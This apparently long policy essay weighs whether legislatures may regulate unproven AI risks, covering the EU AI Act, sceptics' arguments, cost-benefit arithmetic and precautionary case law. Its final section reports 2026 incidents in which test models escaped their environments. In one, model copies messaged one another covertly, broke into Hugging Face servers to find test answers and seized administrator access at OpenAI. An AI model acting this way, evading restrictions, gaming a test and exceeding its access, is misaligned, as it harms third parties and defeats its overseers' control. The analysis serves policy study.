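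The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12 per cent. Together they looked for questions that events would settle by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. If people can name such questions, evidence can weaken their belief, even if it can't refute it.

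Researchers can check the suspicion that a model noticed the test, so it doesn't have to be an excuse. They can run the same test with more or fewer signs that it is a test and see whether the model's behaviour changes. A claim about one model in one situation can be refuted, unlike the claim that "AI will escape some day". Legislators who take this objection seriously should therefore write duties around specific claims, which the Code of Practice partly does by requiring developers to turn scenarios into tests. Developers must also describe what would invalidate their case for releasing a model. Sceptics could fairly ask the authorities for something similar, such as a statement of what results would take loss of control off the list of specified risks.

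### Distraction from present harms

In 2023 an editorial in *Nature* urged people to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today. Many critics agree that attention to extinction draws effort away from biased software, false information and loss of privacy. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) break this argument into steps to test each one. Risto Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, so he has a stake in the answer.

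In their version, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate the debate while they ask for self-regulation, lets companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet. If it has these effects, it distracts people from present harms. The conclusion follows from the premises, so the argument depends on whether they are true.

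Swoboda and colleagues doubt nearly all of these alleged effects. They think ChatGPT explains the rise in investment better than talk of extinction does, and probably caused much of that talk as well. They note that California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems in the same month he vetoed one on catastrophic risk. President Biden's 2023 order on AI also covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Even if the alleged effects were real, attention to one danger need not reduce attention to another. People who worry about AI-made weapons may become more willing to regulate AI in general.

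Some of this evidence is weak. Politicians did act on deepfakes, but they might have done more if nobody had mentioned extinction. Swoboda and colleagues also concede there may be trade-offs. For example, someone worried about bias might want developers to clean their training data first, which someone worried about extinction might consider a waste of effort.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the effect on the public. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in the United Kingdom and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of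 the *New York Times* so that the groups would differ in subject but not in tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes and, in the second and third experiments, how likely each outcome was and how much it would matter.

The headlines about extinction raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause it by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the first experiment, that concern rose slightly. In the second, people rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance after correction for multiple tests. The effect disappeared in the larger third experiment, where people in every group thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones.

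This is good evidence against the idea that the public can only worry about one thing at a time, but it doesn't measure how legislators and officials spend their time, which matters most for legislation. Someone filling in a questionnaire can rate every danger highly, but a parliamentary committee that spends an afternoon on loss of control can't spend that afternoon on hiring software. Five headlines also don't resemble years of lobbying and news coverage.

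The history of the EU's rules supports the distraction argument better than the surveys do. The Code's drafters removed discrimination from the mandatory list but kept loss of control, and the Digital Omnibus postponed the rules for high-risk uses but not the duties on systemic risk. Neither fact proves that one concern displaced the other, but anyone who says that distraction never happens has to explain why the protections against familiar harms were the ones weakened or delayed.

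Even then, it wouldn't follow that the law should leave out large-scale risk. A city whose fire brigade neglects kitchen fires to prepare for an earthquake needs to divide its budget better and keep preparing. Price similarly asks why the same rules can't deal with both kinds of danger.

### Rules that suit the largest firms

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. Critics accuse AI companies of two different versions of it. Bryson suspects that the big developers wanted expensive rules to keep out smaller rivals. Other critics think the companies talk about distant dangers to escape rules on present ones. We would expect a company with the first aim to lobby for binding duties, and one with the second to lobby for self-regulation.

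The public record fits the second plan better but doesn't prove it. Google opposed a binding top tier, Meta refused to sign the Code, and in 2024 Google, Meta and OpenAI all opposed the California bill that the governor vetoed. Swoboda and colleagues add that powerful industries such as tobacco and energy have usually played down the dangers of their products. A company that frightened the public with talk of extinction would be taking an odd risk, because frightened people tend to demand more regulation.

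Lobbying against a rule doesn't show that the rule will hurt a company more than its competitors. If following the Code cost €5 million a year, that would be 0.01 per cent of turnover for a company earning €50 billion and 5 per cent for one earning €100 million. The computation threshold spares most small companies this cost, but not a firm that is just growing large enough to challenge the leaders. Narayanan and Kapoor are particularly concerned about restrictions on open models, which anyone can download and adapt. A strict duty to control misuse would favour companies that sell access through their own servers, because they can monitor their users and a company that gives its model away cannot.

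Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called in 2026 for AI development to slow down. A general slowdown would seem to cost his company revenue, so the call counts against the theory that talk of danger is only a sales technique. A cynic could reply that a slowdown most benefits whoever is ahead when it begins. The details of the proposal matter more than the motive. The cynical explanation would be implausible if every leading company had to slow down while newcomers could still catch up, but applying the same limits to newcomers might keep the current leaders ahead.

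A company can benefit from a good law. Seat belt makers profited when governments made belts compulsory, and the belts still saved lives. The capture argument is a reason to examine who writes the tests, who pays for them and who can challenge them. It doesn't show that the dangers aren't real, or that legislators should wait until somebody is hurt.

### Contested values

Even with a perfect forecast, legislators would still have to decide how much weight to give people who may live in a thousand years. Longtermism is the view that improving the very long-term future is a key moral priority today. Some longtermists regard extinction as far worse than the deaths of everyone now alive, because it would also prevent countless future lives. AlgorithmWatch, a campaign group based in Berlin, has criticised the influence of this philosophy on debates about AI. Milton Mueller, who studies internet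 governance at Georgia Tech, objects on factual grounds and calls artificial general intelligence a myth that distorts policy. Such critics fear that a small group's beliefs will become law before the public has had a chance to discuss them.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that in a liberal democracy, the state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Under this principle, a citizen who has to give up a useful open model can ask for a justification that doesn't depend on somebody else's view of the far future. They think longtermist calculations are especially unsuitable as a basis for such restrictions because an enormous imagined loss can outweigh everything else, however improbable it is.

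The principle is attractive, but if legislators applied it strictly, it would also rule out many laws on animal welfare, conservation and drugs, because reasonable people reject the beliefs behind them. Parliaments decide these questions by voting. A decision not to regulate also rests on contested beliefs, since it exposes people to a danger they may not have agreed to bear. Narayanan and Kapoor would presumably answer that it is worse for a government to coerce people than to fail to protect them, but that view is itself controversial.

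People can also worry about extinction without being longtermists. It would kill all eight billion people alive today, which matters under any ordinary moral theory. The AI Act's duties do not depend on artificial general intelligence, either. A developer has to assess whether its present model can help somebody attack a power grid, and Mueller's doubts about AGI do not affect the result.

The European Parliament and the governments of the member states approved the Act, including its definition of systemic risk, after long public negotiations. The complaint about a lack of debate is fairer when applied to the Code, whose unelected drafters decided which risks every signatory must assess. Whether loss of control deserves more attention than discrimination is partly a question about values, and experts in computer security have no special authority on it. Parliament could vote on the list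 of specified risks, which would give contested values more democratic scrutiny without excluding any of them in advance.

### What the sceptics would do instead

Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk of extinction were negligible. Such policies tend to make society more resilient. For example, a hospital that keeps offline copies of its records and can run for a week without its network is better protected against criminals, faulty updates and AI agents, so people can support these precautions without agreeing on which threat will occur. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to respond faster to new evidence, and forecasters to concentrate on questions whose answers can be checked, such as how AI affects jobs.

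Dean Ball is sceptical about regulation but not about AI. He was the lead writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan before he moved to the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank. In a September 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, he thought strong rules would be premature, even though he put the chance of superintelligence within 20 years at 80 to 90 per cent and said that using AI to develop biological weapons was obviously a real threat.

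Ball's reason is that regulation "invites path dependency", meaning that early choices become hard to undo. Legislators don't yet know whether AI companies will end up as ordinary utilities or as monopolies like Standard Oil. If legislators concentrate on machines that escape control and the real danger turns out to be companies with too much power, they may have weakened the best protection against it. Ball thinks that protection might be open models, which spread the technology among many people. He also considers it possible that open models are a terrible mistake, and this uncertainty is why he wants to wait. He expects computation thresholds to become outdated too, and would rather regulate the companies than individual models.

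He favours combining several imperfect defences against biological weapons. Companies that make synthetic DNA would check their customers and screen their orders, intelligence services would look for people with bad intentions, and health authorities would watch for unusual outbreaks. Some attackers would get past one or two of these defences. He thinks a government that tried to stop every attacker through controls on the AI model would have to intrude massively on private life.

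Ball is less opposed to early action than he first appears. He says that governments are well placed to deal with unlikely catastrophes, because markets and insurance won't do so efficiently. He opposed California's 2024 bill but supported a lighter successor in 2025. No disaster had happened in between, but he had been impressed by what new "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, could do, and this changed his mind. The AI Act's tests are meant to produce the same kind of evidence about what models can do. Ball gave the interview before the escapes of summer 2026, so it can't show what he would conclude from them.

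Anyone who plans to wait has to assume there will be time to act later. Swoboda and colleagues call one version of this assumption the argument from checkpoints. Before a superintelligent machine could threaten humanity, people would have to build it, let it run much of the economy and perhaps give it access to weapons, and they could stop at any of these points. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, once said that people would notice the danger and turn the computers off. Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence could copy itself, break into other systems or persuade people to help it, so most of the later checkpoints would fail. That conclusion follows almost automatically from their definition of superintelligence as something far better than people at nearly everything. The later checkpoints might work quite well for machines that are only somewhat better than people at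 some things.

They are more persuasive about the earlier checkpoints. People would have to recognise a dangerous model before finishing it, and competing companies would have to agree to stop. No leading laboratory joined the pause that the Future of Life Institute called for in 2023.

A law with a trigger is one way to address this difficulty while respecting the demand for evidence. Legislators would write duties in advance that apply only after a specified event, such as a successful test of a dangerous ability or an agent's escape from its developer's network. This could save a lot of time, since the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021 and could not enforce its rules on general-purpose models until August 2026. A trigger would also reduce Ball's worry about committing too early, because the duties would not take effect if the event never happened.

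Triggers depend on someone noticing the event, and the developer usually notices first. If reporting a model's escape would bring expensive duties, the company has a reason to describe it as a minor fault. The sceptics' programme therefore needs at least a binding duty, from the start, to report incidents and test results, with protection for employees who come forward. This duty departs slightly from the principle that law should wait, because it applies before anyone has shown that the models will cause a catastrophe.

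Choosing which event should trigger action is harder. If legislators had decided in 2025 to act once an AI agent broke into another organisation's computers, that condition would have been met within about a year. Such an incident can serve as a warning because most of the damage can be repaired. A deliberate epidemic may not be preceded by a smaller, repairable incident, so a trigger for it would have to rely on laboratory tests of what a model can help people do.

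## When may a legislature act on a risk it cannot yet prove?

Legislatures often make rules about unproven dangers, and courts in the EU and the United States usually let them. The courts are stricter about the minimum evidence required, especially when an agency rather than a parliament makes the rule. A duty to test a model and report the results also needs much less justification than a ban on building it.

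### The evidence dilemma

Researchers who study the effects of an AI model have to wait for people to use it, then collect data and check their findings. By the time they finish, the company has often replaced the model. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026) calls the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma". Governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data.

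Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the report, has long campaigned on AI risk, but the sceptics Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan also took part, Kapoor as a writer and Narayanan as a senior adviser. The report makes no policy recommendations, so neither man had to endorse early regulation. It covers research published before December 2025 and came out in February 2026. By that summer, AI agents had broken out of two companies' test environments.

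The dilemma would matter less if either mistake were easy to correct. A company that finds a fault in its chatbot can change the program overnight. But if it has published the model's parameters for anyone to download, it cannot recall them, as Bengio and colleagues point out. It also cannot undo an epidemic that somebody started with the model's help. Since the 1970s, economists have shown that people who expect to learn more later should give up something now to keep their options open. This favours acting earlier against irreversible harms than against equally large reparable ones.

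Laws can also be hard to reverse, which is why Dean Ball wants to wait. Parliament can repeal a testing duty, although companies will not get back the money they spent complying with it. A rule that drove most developers of open models out of business would be harder to reverse. The argument from irreversibility therefore supports light duties better than drastic ones.

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a related difficulty. While a technology is new, people can easily change it but can't foresee its effects. Once the effects are clear, the technology has become so entrenched that changing it is slow and expensive.

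Leaded petrol is a good example. American companies began selling it in 1923, and public-health scientists warned about it at a government conference two years later. An official committee found no good grounds for a ban and recommended more research, most of which the industry then paid for. By the time the US government began to phase it out in the 1970s, manufacturers had spent decades designing engines and refineries around it. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in 2021.

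The scientists of 1925 had more evidence than a thought experiment, because lead was a known poison and workers had died while making the additive. They couldn't prove that the small amounts in exhaust fumes would hurt the public. Their case supports acting on a known hazard before anyone has measured its full effects. AI-assisted hacking fits that description more closely than a machine that takes over the world.

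Collingridge wanted governments to prefer technologies that people could still correct after a mistake, rather than try harder to predict the future. For AI, this might mean requiring hospitals to remain able to work without an AI model, or requiring developers to show that they can shut a model down. Such rules would be useful even if legislators had misjudged which danger was coming.

### Evidence that companies have little reason to collect

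A legislature benefits from waiting for proof of a risk only if evidence arrives in the meantime. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding proof before regulating can keep that proof from appearing, because AI companies have most of the relevant information and few reasons to publish it.

In February 2023, Microsoft released Bing Chat, a chatbot that sometimes threatened its users. The company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. A company can get into legal trouble by writing down what it knows about a danger. In a 1981 case about fires in the Ford Pinto, a California court relied partly on internal documents to show that Ford had known about the car's dangerous fuel tank. Casper and colleagues quote a legal guide that warns firms about such documents. Unless the law requires a company to look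 for dangers and record them, its lawyers may prefer that engineers put nothing in writing.

Researchers outside the companies can fill only some of the gaps. They study what they can measure, so they know more about whether a model uses insulting language than about its effects on a society over ten years. Many also depend on technology companies for money or jobs. Casper and colleagues compare this to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries, where companies called for more research to delay regulation.

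The comparison with tobacco shows that people can misuse a demand for evidence, but not that everyone who demands it today is doing so. By 1965 scientists had strong evidence that smoking caused lung cancer, whereas nobody has comparable data on AI catastrophes. The argument about missing information is better than the one about motives because it applies even if every company is honest.

Casper and colleagues distinguish two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do, for example by banning a model. Process regulation governs how they do it, for example by requiring them to register a model or document its risks. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is substantive regulation, and a nutrition label requirement is process regulation. They accept that scientific ignorance can justify postponing substantive rules, but they see that ignorance as the reason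 to have process rules.

They list 15 process duties and powers that would produce evidence. Developers would have to:

- register their most advanced models, even ones they don't intend to release
- assess risks themselves and pay for an independent assessment
- monitor how people use a model and report serious incidents
- document their security, their computing power and their procedures for shutting a model down

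The law would also protect whistleblowers, and courts could compare developers' documents, which would make a careless firm look bad beside its competitors. In February 2025, Casper and colleagues checked seven jurisdictions for the 15 measures. They found that the EU had nine in full and five in part, while the United States had only one in full, a government institute for AI safety.

They also defend computation thresholds for this limited purpose. Wrongly requiring a developer to register a harmless model creates some unnecessary paperwork, whereas wrongly banning the model would be a much more serious mistake.

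The article that Casper and colleagues criticise most is closer to their own position than they suggest. In 2024, the computer scientist Rishi Bommasani and 16 others, including Narayanan, proposed that risks should meet "a high evidentiary standard" before legislators adopt "highly committal policy". They wanted research on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with a search engine or ordinary software, and a blueprint that matched policies to different future conditions, much like a law with triggers. They mentioned incident reporting and monitoring, but gave regulators no particular role in them. Casper and colleagues call these proposals "unworkably vague" and complain that the article did not disclose five of the 17 authors' ties to AI companies. Those ties are a reason to read the article carefully, but they don't make its argument wrong.

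The two camps have since moved closer together. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Bommasani helped to write, recommends "evidence-generating policy", meaning rules that produce the information legislators will need later. Because the science of evaluating AI is immature, the report accepts as evidence any systematic analysis that takes account of current science and the wider context, rather than requiring the equivalent of the randomised trials that medicine can insist on. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), AI researchers from several countries similarly ask governments to set up reporting by the leading developers.

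Article 55 of the AI Act fits this agreement only in part. Its duties to evaluate models, assess risks and report incidents are process rules that generate evidence. But developers must also mitigate the risks, and the Code of Practice forbids them to proceed with a model whose risk is unacceptable. The argument about missing evidence doesn't justify these substantive limits. They require a separate argument that the danger is serious enough to justify the burden of preventing it.

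### What is a precaution worth?

Suppose a regime for advanced AI costs €200 million a year, counting the companies' work, the officials' salaries and the useful products that never appear. Suppose it also cuts the yearly chance of a disaster by a tenth, so that a 1 per cent chance becomes 0.9 per cent. If *p* is the yearly probability without the regime and *L* is the loss, the regime prevents an expected loss of 0.1 × *p* × *L* each year. It breaks even when

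0.1 × *p* × *L* = €200 million, or *p* = €2 billion ÷ *L*

| Loss if the disaster happens | Yearly probability at which the regime breaks even |
|---|---|
| €100 billion | 2% |
| €1 trillion | 0.2% |
| €10 trillion | 0.02%, or one in 5,000 |

The largest of these losses is similar to the International Monetary Fund's estimates of the output the world lost to Covid-19. If a disaster on that scale is possible, legislators can justify the regime even if they think the disaster is unlikely.

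The assumption that the regime cuts the risk by a tenth matters as much as the probability of disaster. If the true reduction is a hundredth, every percentage in the table becomes ten times higher, and a €100 billion disaster would have to be 20 per cent likely each year to justify the regime. Nobody has measured how much the AI Act's duties reduce any of the risks. Defenders of the Act may find the assumed reduction harder to defend than the probability, which sceptics usually dispute.

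The same kind of arithmetic shows why gathering evidence can be sensible even when the full regime is a bad investment. Suppose AI could cause a loss of €1 trillion. Legislators think there is a one in ten chance that the yearly risk of this loss is 1 per cent, and that otherwise the risk is negligible. If the risk is 1 per cent, the expected loss is €10 billion a year, and the regime prevents €1 billion of it. Because there is only a one in ten chance that the risk is that high, the regime's expected benefit is €100 million a year, half its cost.

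Suppose a testing duty costs €20 million a year and has a 50 per cent chance of revealing the danger if it exists. If the tests reveal it, legislators would adopt the full regime, for a net benefit of €800 million a year. The danger has a 10 per cent chance of existing, so the chance that the tests reveal it is 0.1 × 0.5 = 5 per cent. The tests' expected benefit is therefore €40 million a year, twice their cost.

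The tests are worth this much only if legislators act on the results. False alarms would reduce their value, because each one would lead parliament to adopt a useless regime costing €200 million a year. In this example, the tests stop being worthwhile if the chance of a false alarm when AI is safe exceeds about 11 per cent.

### Tiny probabilities and enormous losses

The break-even formula doesn't limit the size of the loss, so however small the probability, someone can imagine a loss large enough to justify the regime, or even a regime that costs a thousand times more. A one-in-a-billion yearly chance would justify the regime if the loss were €2 quintillion (a 2 followed by 18 zeros). That is thousands of times the world's wealth, but a person who counts trillions of possible future lives easily reaches such figures.

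Philosophers call a way of making decisions fanatical if it requires giving up any certain benefit, however large, for any chance, however tiny, of something sufficiently good. In Nick Bostrom's story *Pascal's Mugging* (2009), an unarmed mugger asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with an astronomical reward. Pascal doubts him, but the mugger can raise the offer until the expected value favours handing over the wallet. A legislature that reasoned this way would have to give the most money to whoever described the worst catastrophe.

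Some philosophers nevertheless defend fanaticism, including Hayden Wilkinson in *In Defence of Fanaticism* (2022). One argument for it begins with the claim that preventing a 99 per cent chance of losing €10 billion seems better than preventing a certain loss of €1 billion. Preventing a 98 per cent chance of losing €100 billion seems better still, and each further step again multiplies the loss by ten and the probability by 0.99. After 2,000 steps the probability is about two in a billion, yet if every step was an improvement, the parliament should spend its money on preventing the remote loss rather than the certain one.

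Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to reject one of the steps or deny that the improvements add up. Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas show in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that either choice has an awkward consequence. A theory that isn't fanatical must either sometimes refuse a vastly better outcome because its probability is very slightly lower, or give up the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C.

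The first way out isn't awkward for losses of money, because those losses have a limit. After five steps the loss is €100 trillion, and a sixth would take it above the total wealth of the world. The probability is still 95 per cent, so the argument stops long before it reaches a small probability.

Counting lives raises the limit greatly. Governments often put a price on each life saved when they assess rules on road safety or pollution. At €5 million each, the deaths of all eight billion people would be a loss of €40,000 trillion, and the regime would break even at a yearly probability of one in 20 million. Even the superforecasters' median estimate, a 0.38 per cent chance that AI causes extinction by 2100, would then easily justify the regime. Spread evenly over the period, that estimate is about 0.005 per cent a year, and cutting it by a tenth would be worth nearly €200 billion annually.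 Reducing the risk by one part in 10,000 would be enough for the regime to break even.

Setting a limit on losses therefore prevents the most absurd results but leaves a calculation that few people would trust. Nobody can tell whether reporting duties lower the chance of extinction by a tenth or by one part in 10,000, or whether they raise it. Some sceptics think restricting AI would add to the danger. If legislators count every remote way a rule might prevent extinction, they also have to count the remote ways it might cause it.

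Another response is to ignore very small probabilities. In the eighteenth century, the French naturalist Buffon proposed treating any chance below one in 10,000 as zero, because that is roughly a healthy 56-year-old man's chance of dying in the next 24 hours, and he doesn't worry about it. This works for a single decision but not for a government that makes many. If each of 100 chemical plants has a one-in-20,000 chance of a deadly accident, an inspector who ignores each risk also ignores a chance of about one in 200 that at least one plant will have such an accident.

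Cass Sunstein, a Harvard law professor who oversaw federal regulation in the Obama White House, argues in *Laws of Fear* (2005) that a strong precautionary principle would forbid every option, including doing nothing. For example, a government that bans a new drug until someone proves it safe protects people from its side effects but leaves them exposed to the disease it might treat.

He also warns of probability neglect, the tendency to focus on a frightening outcome and overlook how unlikely it is. In an experiment by the psychologists Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee, the median participant would pay $7 to avoid a 1 per cent chance of a painful electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99 per cent chance. To avoid the same chances of losing $20, the median participant would pay $1 and $18. Extinction is far more frightening than an electric shock, so legislators who hear about it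 might easily make the same mistake.

In *Averting Catastrophe* (2021), Sunstein accepts that governments may sometimes choose the policy with the least bad worst case. This is most reasonable when they can't assign probabilities, the possible harm is catastrophic, and preventing it wouldn't be too burdensome or create a comparable danger. Testing the most advanced models could meet those conditions. A worldwide ban on AI research would be less likely to meet them, because it might delay medical treatments for many people and would need intrusive policing.

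Lawyers reach a similar result through proportionality, the principle that a measure should suit its aim, restrict no more than necessary and not impose excessive burdens. This prevents the mugger's trick in most cases. However terrible the imagined disaster, a government can't justify a ban if a test and some security measures would protect people equally well. Proportionality is less helpful if only a ban would work, because legislators still have to decide whether the evidence is good enough. The courts have developed some rules about that.

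### The EU's test: no mere conjecture

The leading EU case concerns animal feed. Farmers used to give livestock small doses of antibiotics to make the animals grow faster. One was virginiamycin, which only the drug company Pfizer produced. Denmark feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant to it and pass the resistance to bacteria in people, and that related medicines would then stop working. Denmark banned virginiamycin in feed and sent the European Commission its evidence.

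According to Segnana's *The Precautionary Principle* (2002), the EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition sympathised with Denmark's concern but found no immediate risk to public health there. It said a full assessment would require figures on how much resistance moved from animals to people. Denmark then submitted an experiment on live rats that supported the idea that resistance could spread this way, but the committee replied that it added nothing new. EU governments in the Council still banned virginiamycin and three other antibiotics in feed in December 1998, describing the ban as an interim precaution, and Pfizer sued.

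In September 2002 the EU's Court of First Instance, now called the General Court, upheld the ban. It held that the authorities could act without conclusive evidence and before people fell ill, since precaution is meant to prevent illness. But they could not act on a "purely hypothetical" risk or on "mere conjecture which has not been scientifically verified". They needed adequate support for the risk in the scientific data available at the time.

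The court also held that independent experts must assess the risk as thoroughly as the data allow, and that political authorities then decide how much risk society should accept. The authorities may reject the experts' advice only if they give reasons of at least the same scientific quality. Segnana thinks this division is right because scientists on a committee have no democratic mandate. The judges gave weight to irreversibility too. They called resistance to antibiotics "virtually irreversible" and let the Council protect medicines that doctors in Denmark hardly used yet.

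The rat experiment is the part of the Pfizer case most useful for thinking about AI. It showed that a harmful process could happen in a living animal, without showing that any person had been hurt. A test in which a model copies itself to another computer provides the same kind of evidence. Both are imperfect stand-ins for the real world, and Bengio and colleagues warn that test results before a model's release often fail to predict what it does afterwards. But the Pfizer judgment doesn't require a perfect experiment. An untested argument that almost any machine would resist being switched off looks much more like conjecture.

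The European Commission's *Communication from the Commission on the precautionary principle* (2000) gives more practical guidance. Before officials invoke the principle, they should identify a possible harmful effect, evaluate the science as fully as possible and establish that the risk remains uncertain. They may rely on a minority of scientists if those scientists are credible and respected. Precaution need not mean a ban, either, because officials can also pay for research or warn the public. If they do act, their measures should be:

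- proportional to the level of protection they have chosen
- free of discrimination between similar cases
- consistent with earlier measures in similar fields
- based on the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting
- open to review as the science develops
- able to assign responsibility for producing the missing evidence

The last criterion resembles the evidence-generating rules discussed in the AI debate 25 years later. But the guidance doesn't let officials make every company prove that its product is safe. Consumers must usually show that a product is dangerous, with exceptions for medicines, pesticides and food additives, according to EUR-Lex's official summary, *The precautionary principle*. For other products, the authorities can shift the burden to the producer only case by case. The AI Act shifts part of the burden by requiring developers to assess their models, but they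 don't need the Commission's approval before selling them.

The AI Act's rules do fairly well against this list. They are weakest on review, because neither the Act nor the Code describes what findings would remove loss of control from the specified risks.

The European Commission acknowledges that the guidance cannot change the treaties or other EU legislation. The guidance mainly affects the Commission itself, because EU courts can check whether an institution has followed its own published guidelines. The Pfizer judgment applies beyond the Commission. It concerned a ban adopted by the Council, and the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, used very similar words in a 2003 case about genetically modified food. But judges give the EU institutions broad discretion in complex scientific matters and intervene only if they find a manifest error, a misuse of power or a clear excess of authority.

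That discretion is especially wide for general legislation. In the Blaise case of 2019, French activists on trial for damaging containers of the weedkiller Roundup argued that the EU's pesticide law was not precautionary enough. According to *Fact or Fiction*, a commentary on the case, the Court of Justice held that the legislature must set up a framework that gives authorities enough information to assess the risks. The commentary criticizes the judges for then checking only whether the law was adequate in general. Another commentary, *Judicial Review of Compliance with the Precautionary Principle from Paraquat to Blaise*, treats precaution as a limit on the institutions' discretion, so a court could in principle strike down a law for protecting people too little as well as too much.

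A developer would therefore find it hard to overturn the systemic-risk rules by calling them speculative. The rules first require companies to find out what the risks are, which is close to what the Court asked for in Blaise. The listed risks also include cyberattacks and disinformation, so the case for the rules doesn't depend on loss of control. The developer would have a better chance of overturning a particular decision, such as an order to withdraw a model because officials feared that it might escape. The Commission would then need test results, incident reports or a careful scientific assessment of that model.

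### The American test: a significant risk

The best-known American case concerns benzene, which is found in petrol and many industrial products and causes leukaemia. In 1978 the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit for benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. It had good evidence about much higher exposures but little about those below the old limit. OSHA reasoned that nobody had found a safe level for a substance that causes cancer, so employers should reduce it as far as they could afford. The rule would have cost employers hundreds of millions of dollars.

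The Supreme Court struck it down in 1980. In the leading opinion, Justice John Paul Stevens held that OSHA first had to show, with substantial evidence, that the old limit more likely than not left workers exposed to a significant risk. Without that requirement, OSHA could impose enormous costs for almost no benefit, because thousands of workplace substances might cause cancer.

This requirement is less demanding than it sounds. OSHA had to show that a significant risk probably existed, without having to show that a worker would probably get cancer, and the risk could be quite small. Stevens suggested that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water was clearly insignificant, while a reasonable person might well act on a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from breathing petrol fumes. He added that the requirement was not a "mathematical straitjacket" and that an agency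 could rely on cautious assumptions if reputable scientists supported them.

OSHA might even have won with its opponents' numbers. An industry witness had estimated at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers, which is roughly a one in 2,000 chance of death over 45 years in the job. That is half the risk that Stevens thought a reasonable person might act on. But OSHA had rejected the estimate and insisted that nobody could calculate the benefits precisely. In 1987 it adopted the limit of 1 part per million again, this time with its own figures. The demand for evidence produced a better-supported rule but left workers under the old limit for seven more years.

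Stevens also wrote that OSHA could require employers to monitor the air and give workers medical tests even when exposure was below the limit it could justify. The results would show whether OSHA's assumptions were right and might justify a lower limit later. This is the same idea as evidence-generating policy for AI, and Stevens's opinion came 45 years before the California report.

An AI regulator held to the benzene standard could meet it most easily for hacking, because it could count attacks and measure how much a model helps in them. For loss of control, it could use incidents and controlled tests, but it would need experts to explain how these bear on a serious accident. A survey of forecasts would probably not be enough, since forecasters have no agreed method for turning what they know into a probability. Justice Lewis Powell voted against the benzene rule, but he thought an agency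 could rely on expert opinion where no known method could produce a reasonable number.

Stevens was interpreting the law on workplace safety, not setting a constitutional minimum for evidence. Only some of the justices joined his opinion, and a different statute can set a different standard. Four years earlier, a federal appeals court had upheld limits on lead in petrol under a law about emissions that "will endanger" public health. The court let the Environmental Protection Agency act on a significant risk without proof that exhaust fumes had already harmed anyone.

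Congress has much more freedom than any agency to act on an unproven risk. In a 1993 case about cable television, the Supreme Court held that an ordinary economic law may rest on "rational speculation unsupported by evidence or empirical data". A federal duty to test AI models would normally have to meet only this very low standard.

Courts scrutinize laws that restrict constitutional rights more closely, but may still let a legislature act under uncertainty. In *Gonzales v. Carhart* (2007), the Supreme Court upheld a ban on one method of abortion although doctors disagreed about whether it was ever medically necessary, and referred to legislatures' "wide discretion" in such disputes. A legal commentary, *Whole Woman's Health Gonzales v. Carhart* (2016), argues that the phrase applied only to a choice between procedures that differed marginally in safety. For AI, freedom of speech is the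 right most likely to matter. A developer might object that a law controls what its model may write or forces the company to publish opinions about its own product, and Congress would then need real evidence.

Justice William Rehnquist, who provided the fifth vote against the benzene rule, thought elected legislators should decide whether to spend large sums to prevent deaths that might never occur. In his view, Congress had passed that choice to an agency without telling it how to choose. The EU's legislators left a similar choice open when they required AI developers to mitigate systemic risks without defining an acceptable level of risk.

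## Which of the feared risks are still speculative?

Cyber offence is no longer a speculative risk, because criminals already use AI models to break into computer networks and extort money. The other three risks that the Code of Practice singles out are harder to classify. AI agents have escaped their developers' control for a few days, but nobody is known to have lost control of one for good. Chatbots change people's minds in experiments, and they help novices more with questions about dangerous biology than with laboratory work. None of the four risks has led to the large-scale harm that the AI Act is meant to prevent, so judging how likely that harm is depends largely on how far one can reason from small events to large ones.

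### The break-ins of 2026

To measure how well their models can hack, AI companies use "capture the flag" exercises, in which a model has to break into a simulated network and retrieve hidden data. They usually switch off the safeguards used in the public version to find out the most the model can do. Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all disclosed that models taking such tests had got into the computers of real organisations.

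The most serious case was OpenAI's. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) traces most of the activity to a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Many copies of the model were working on separate tasks, without internet access or permission to communicate. They found ways to leave one another messages and get onto the internet, then broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to the test. They ran code on dozens of its servers, took full control of one, and obtained a limited amount of private data and credentials for Hugging Face's messaging platform. In late July, OpenAI updated its first announcement to add that the models had used four accounts on four other online services. The models also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says its customers' data was not affected.

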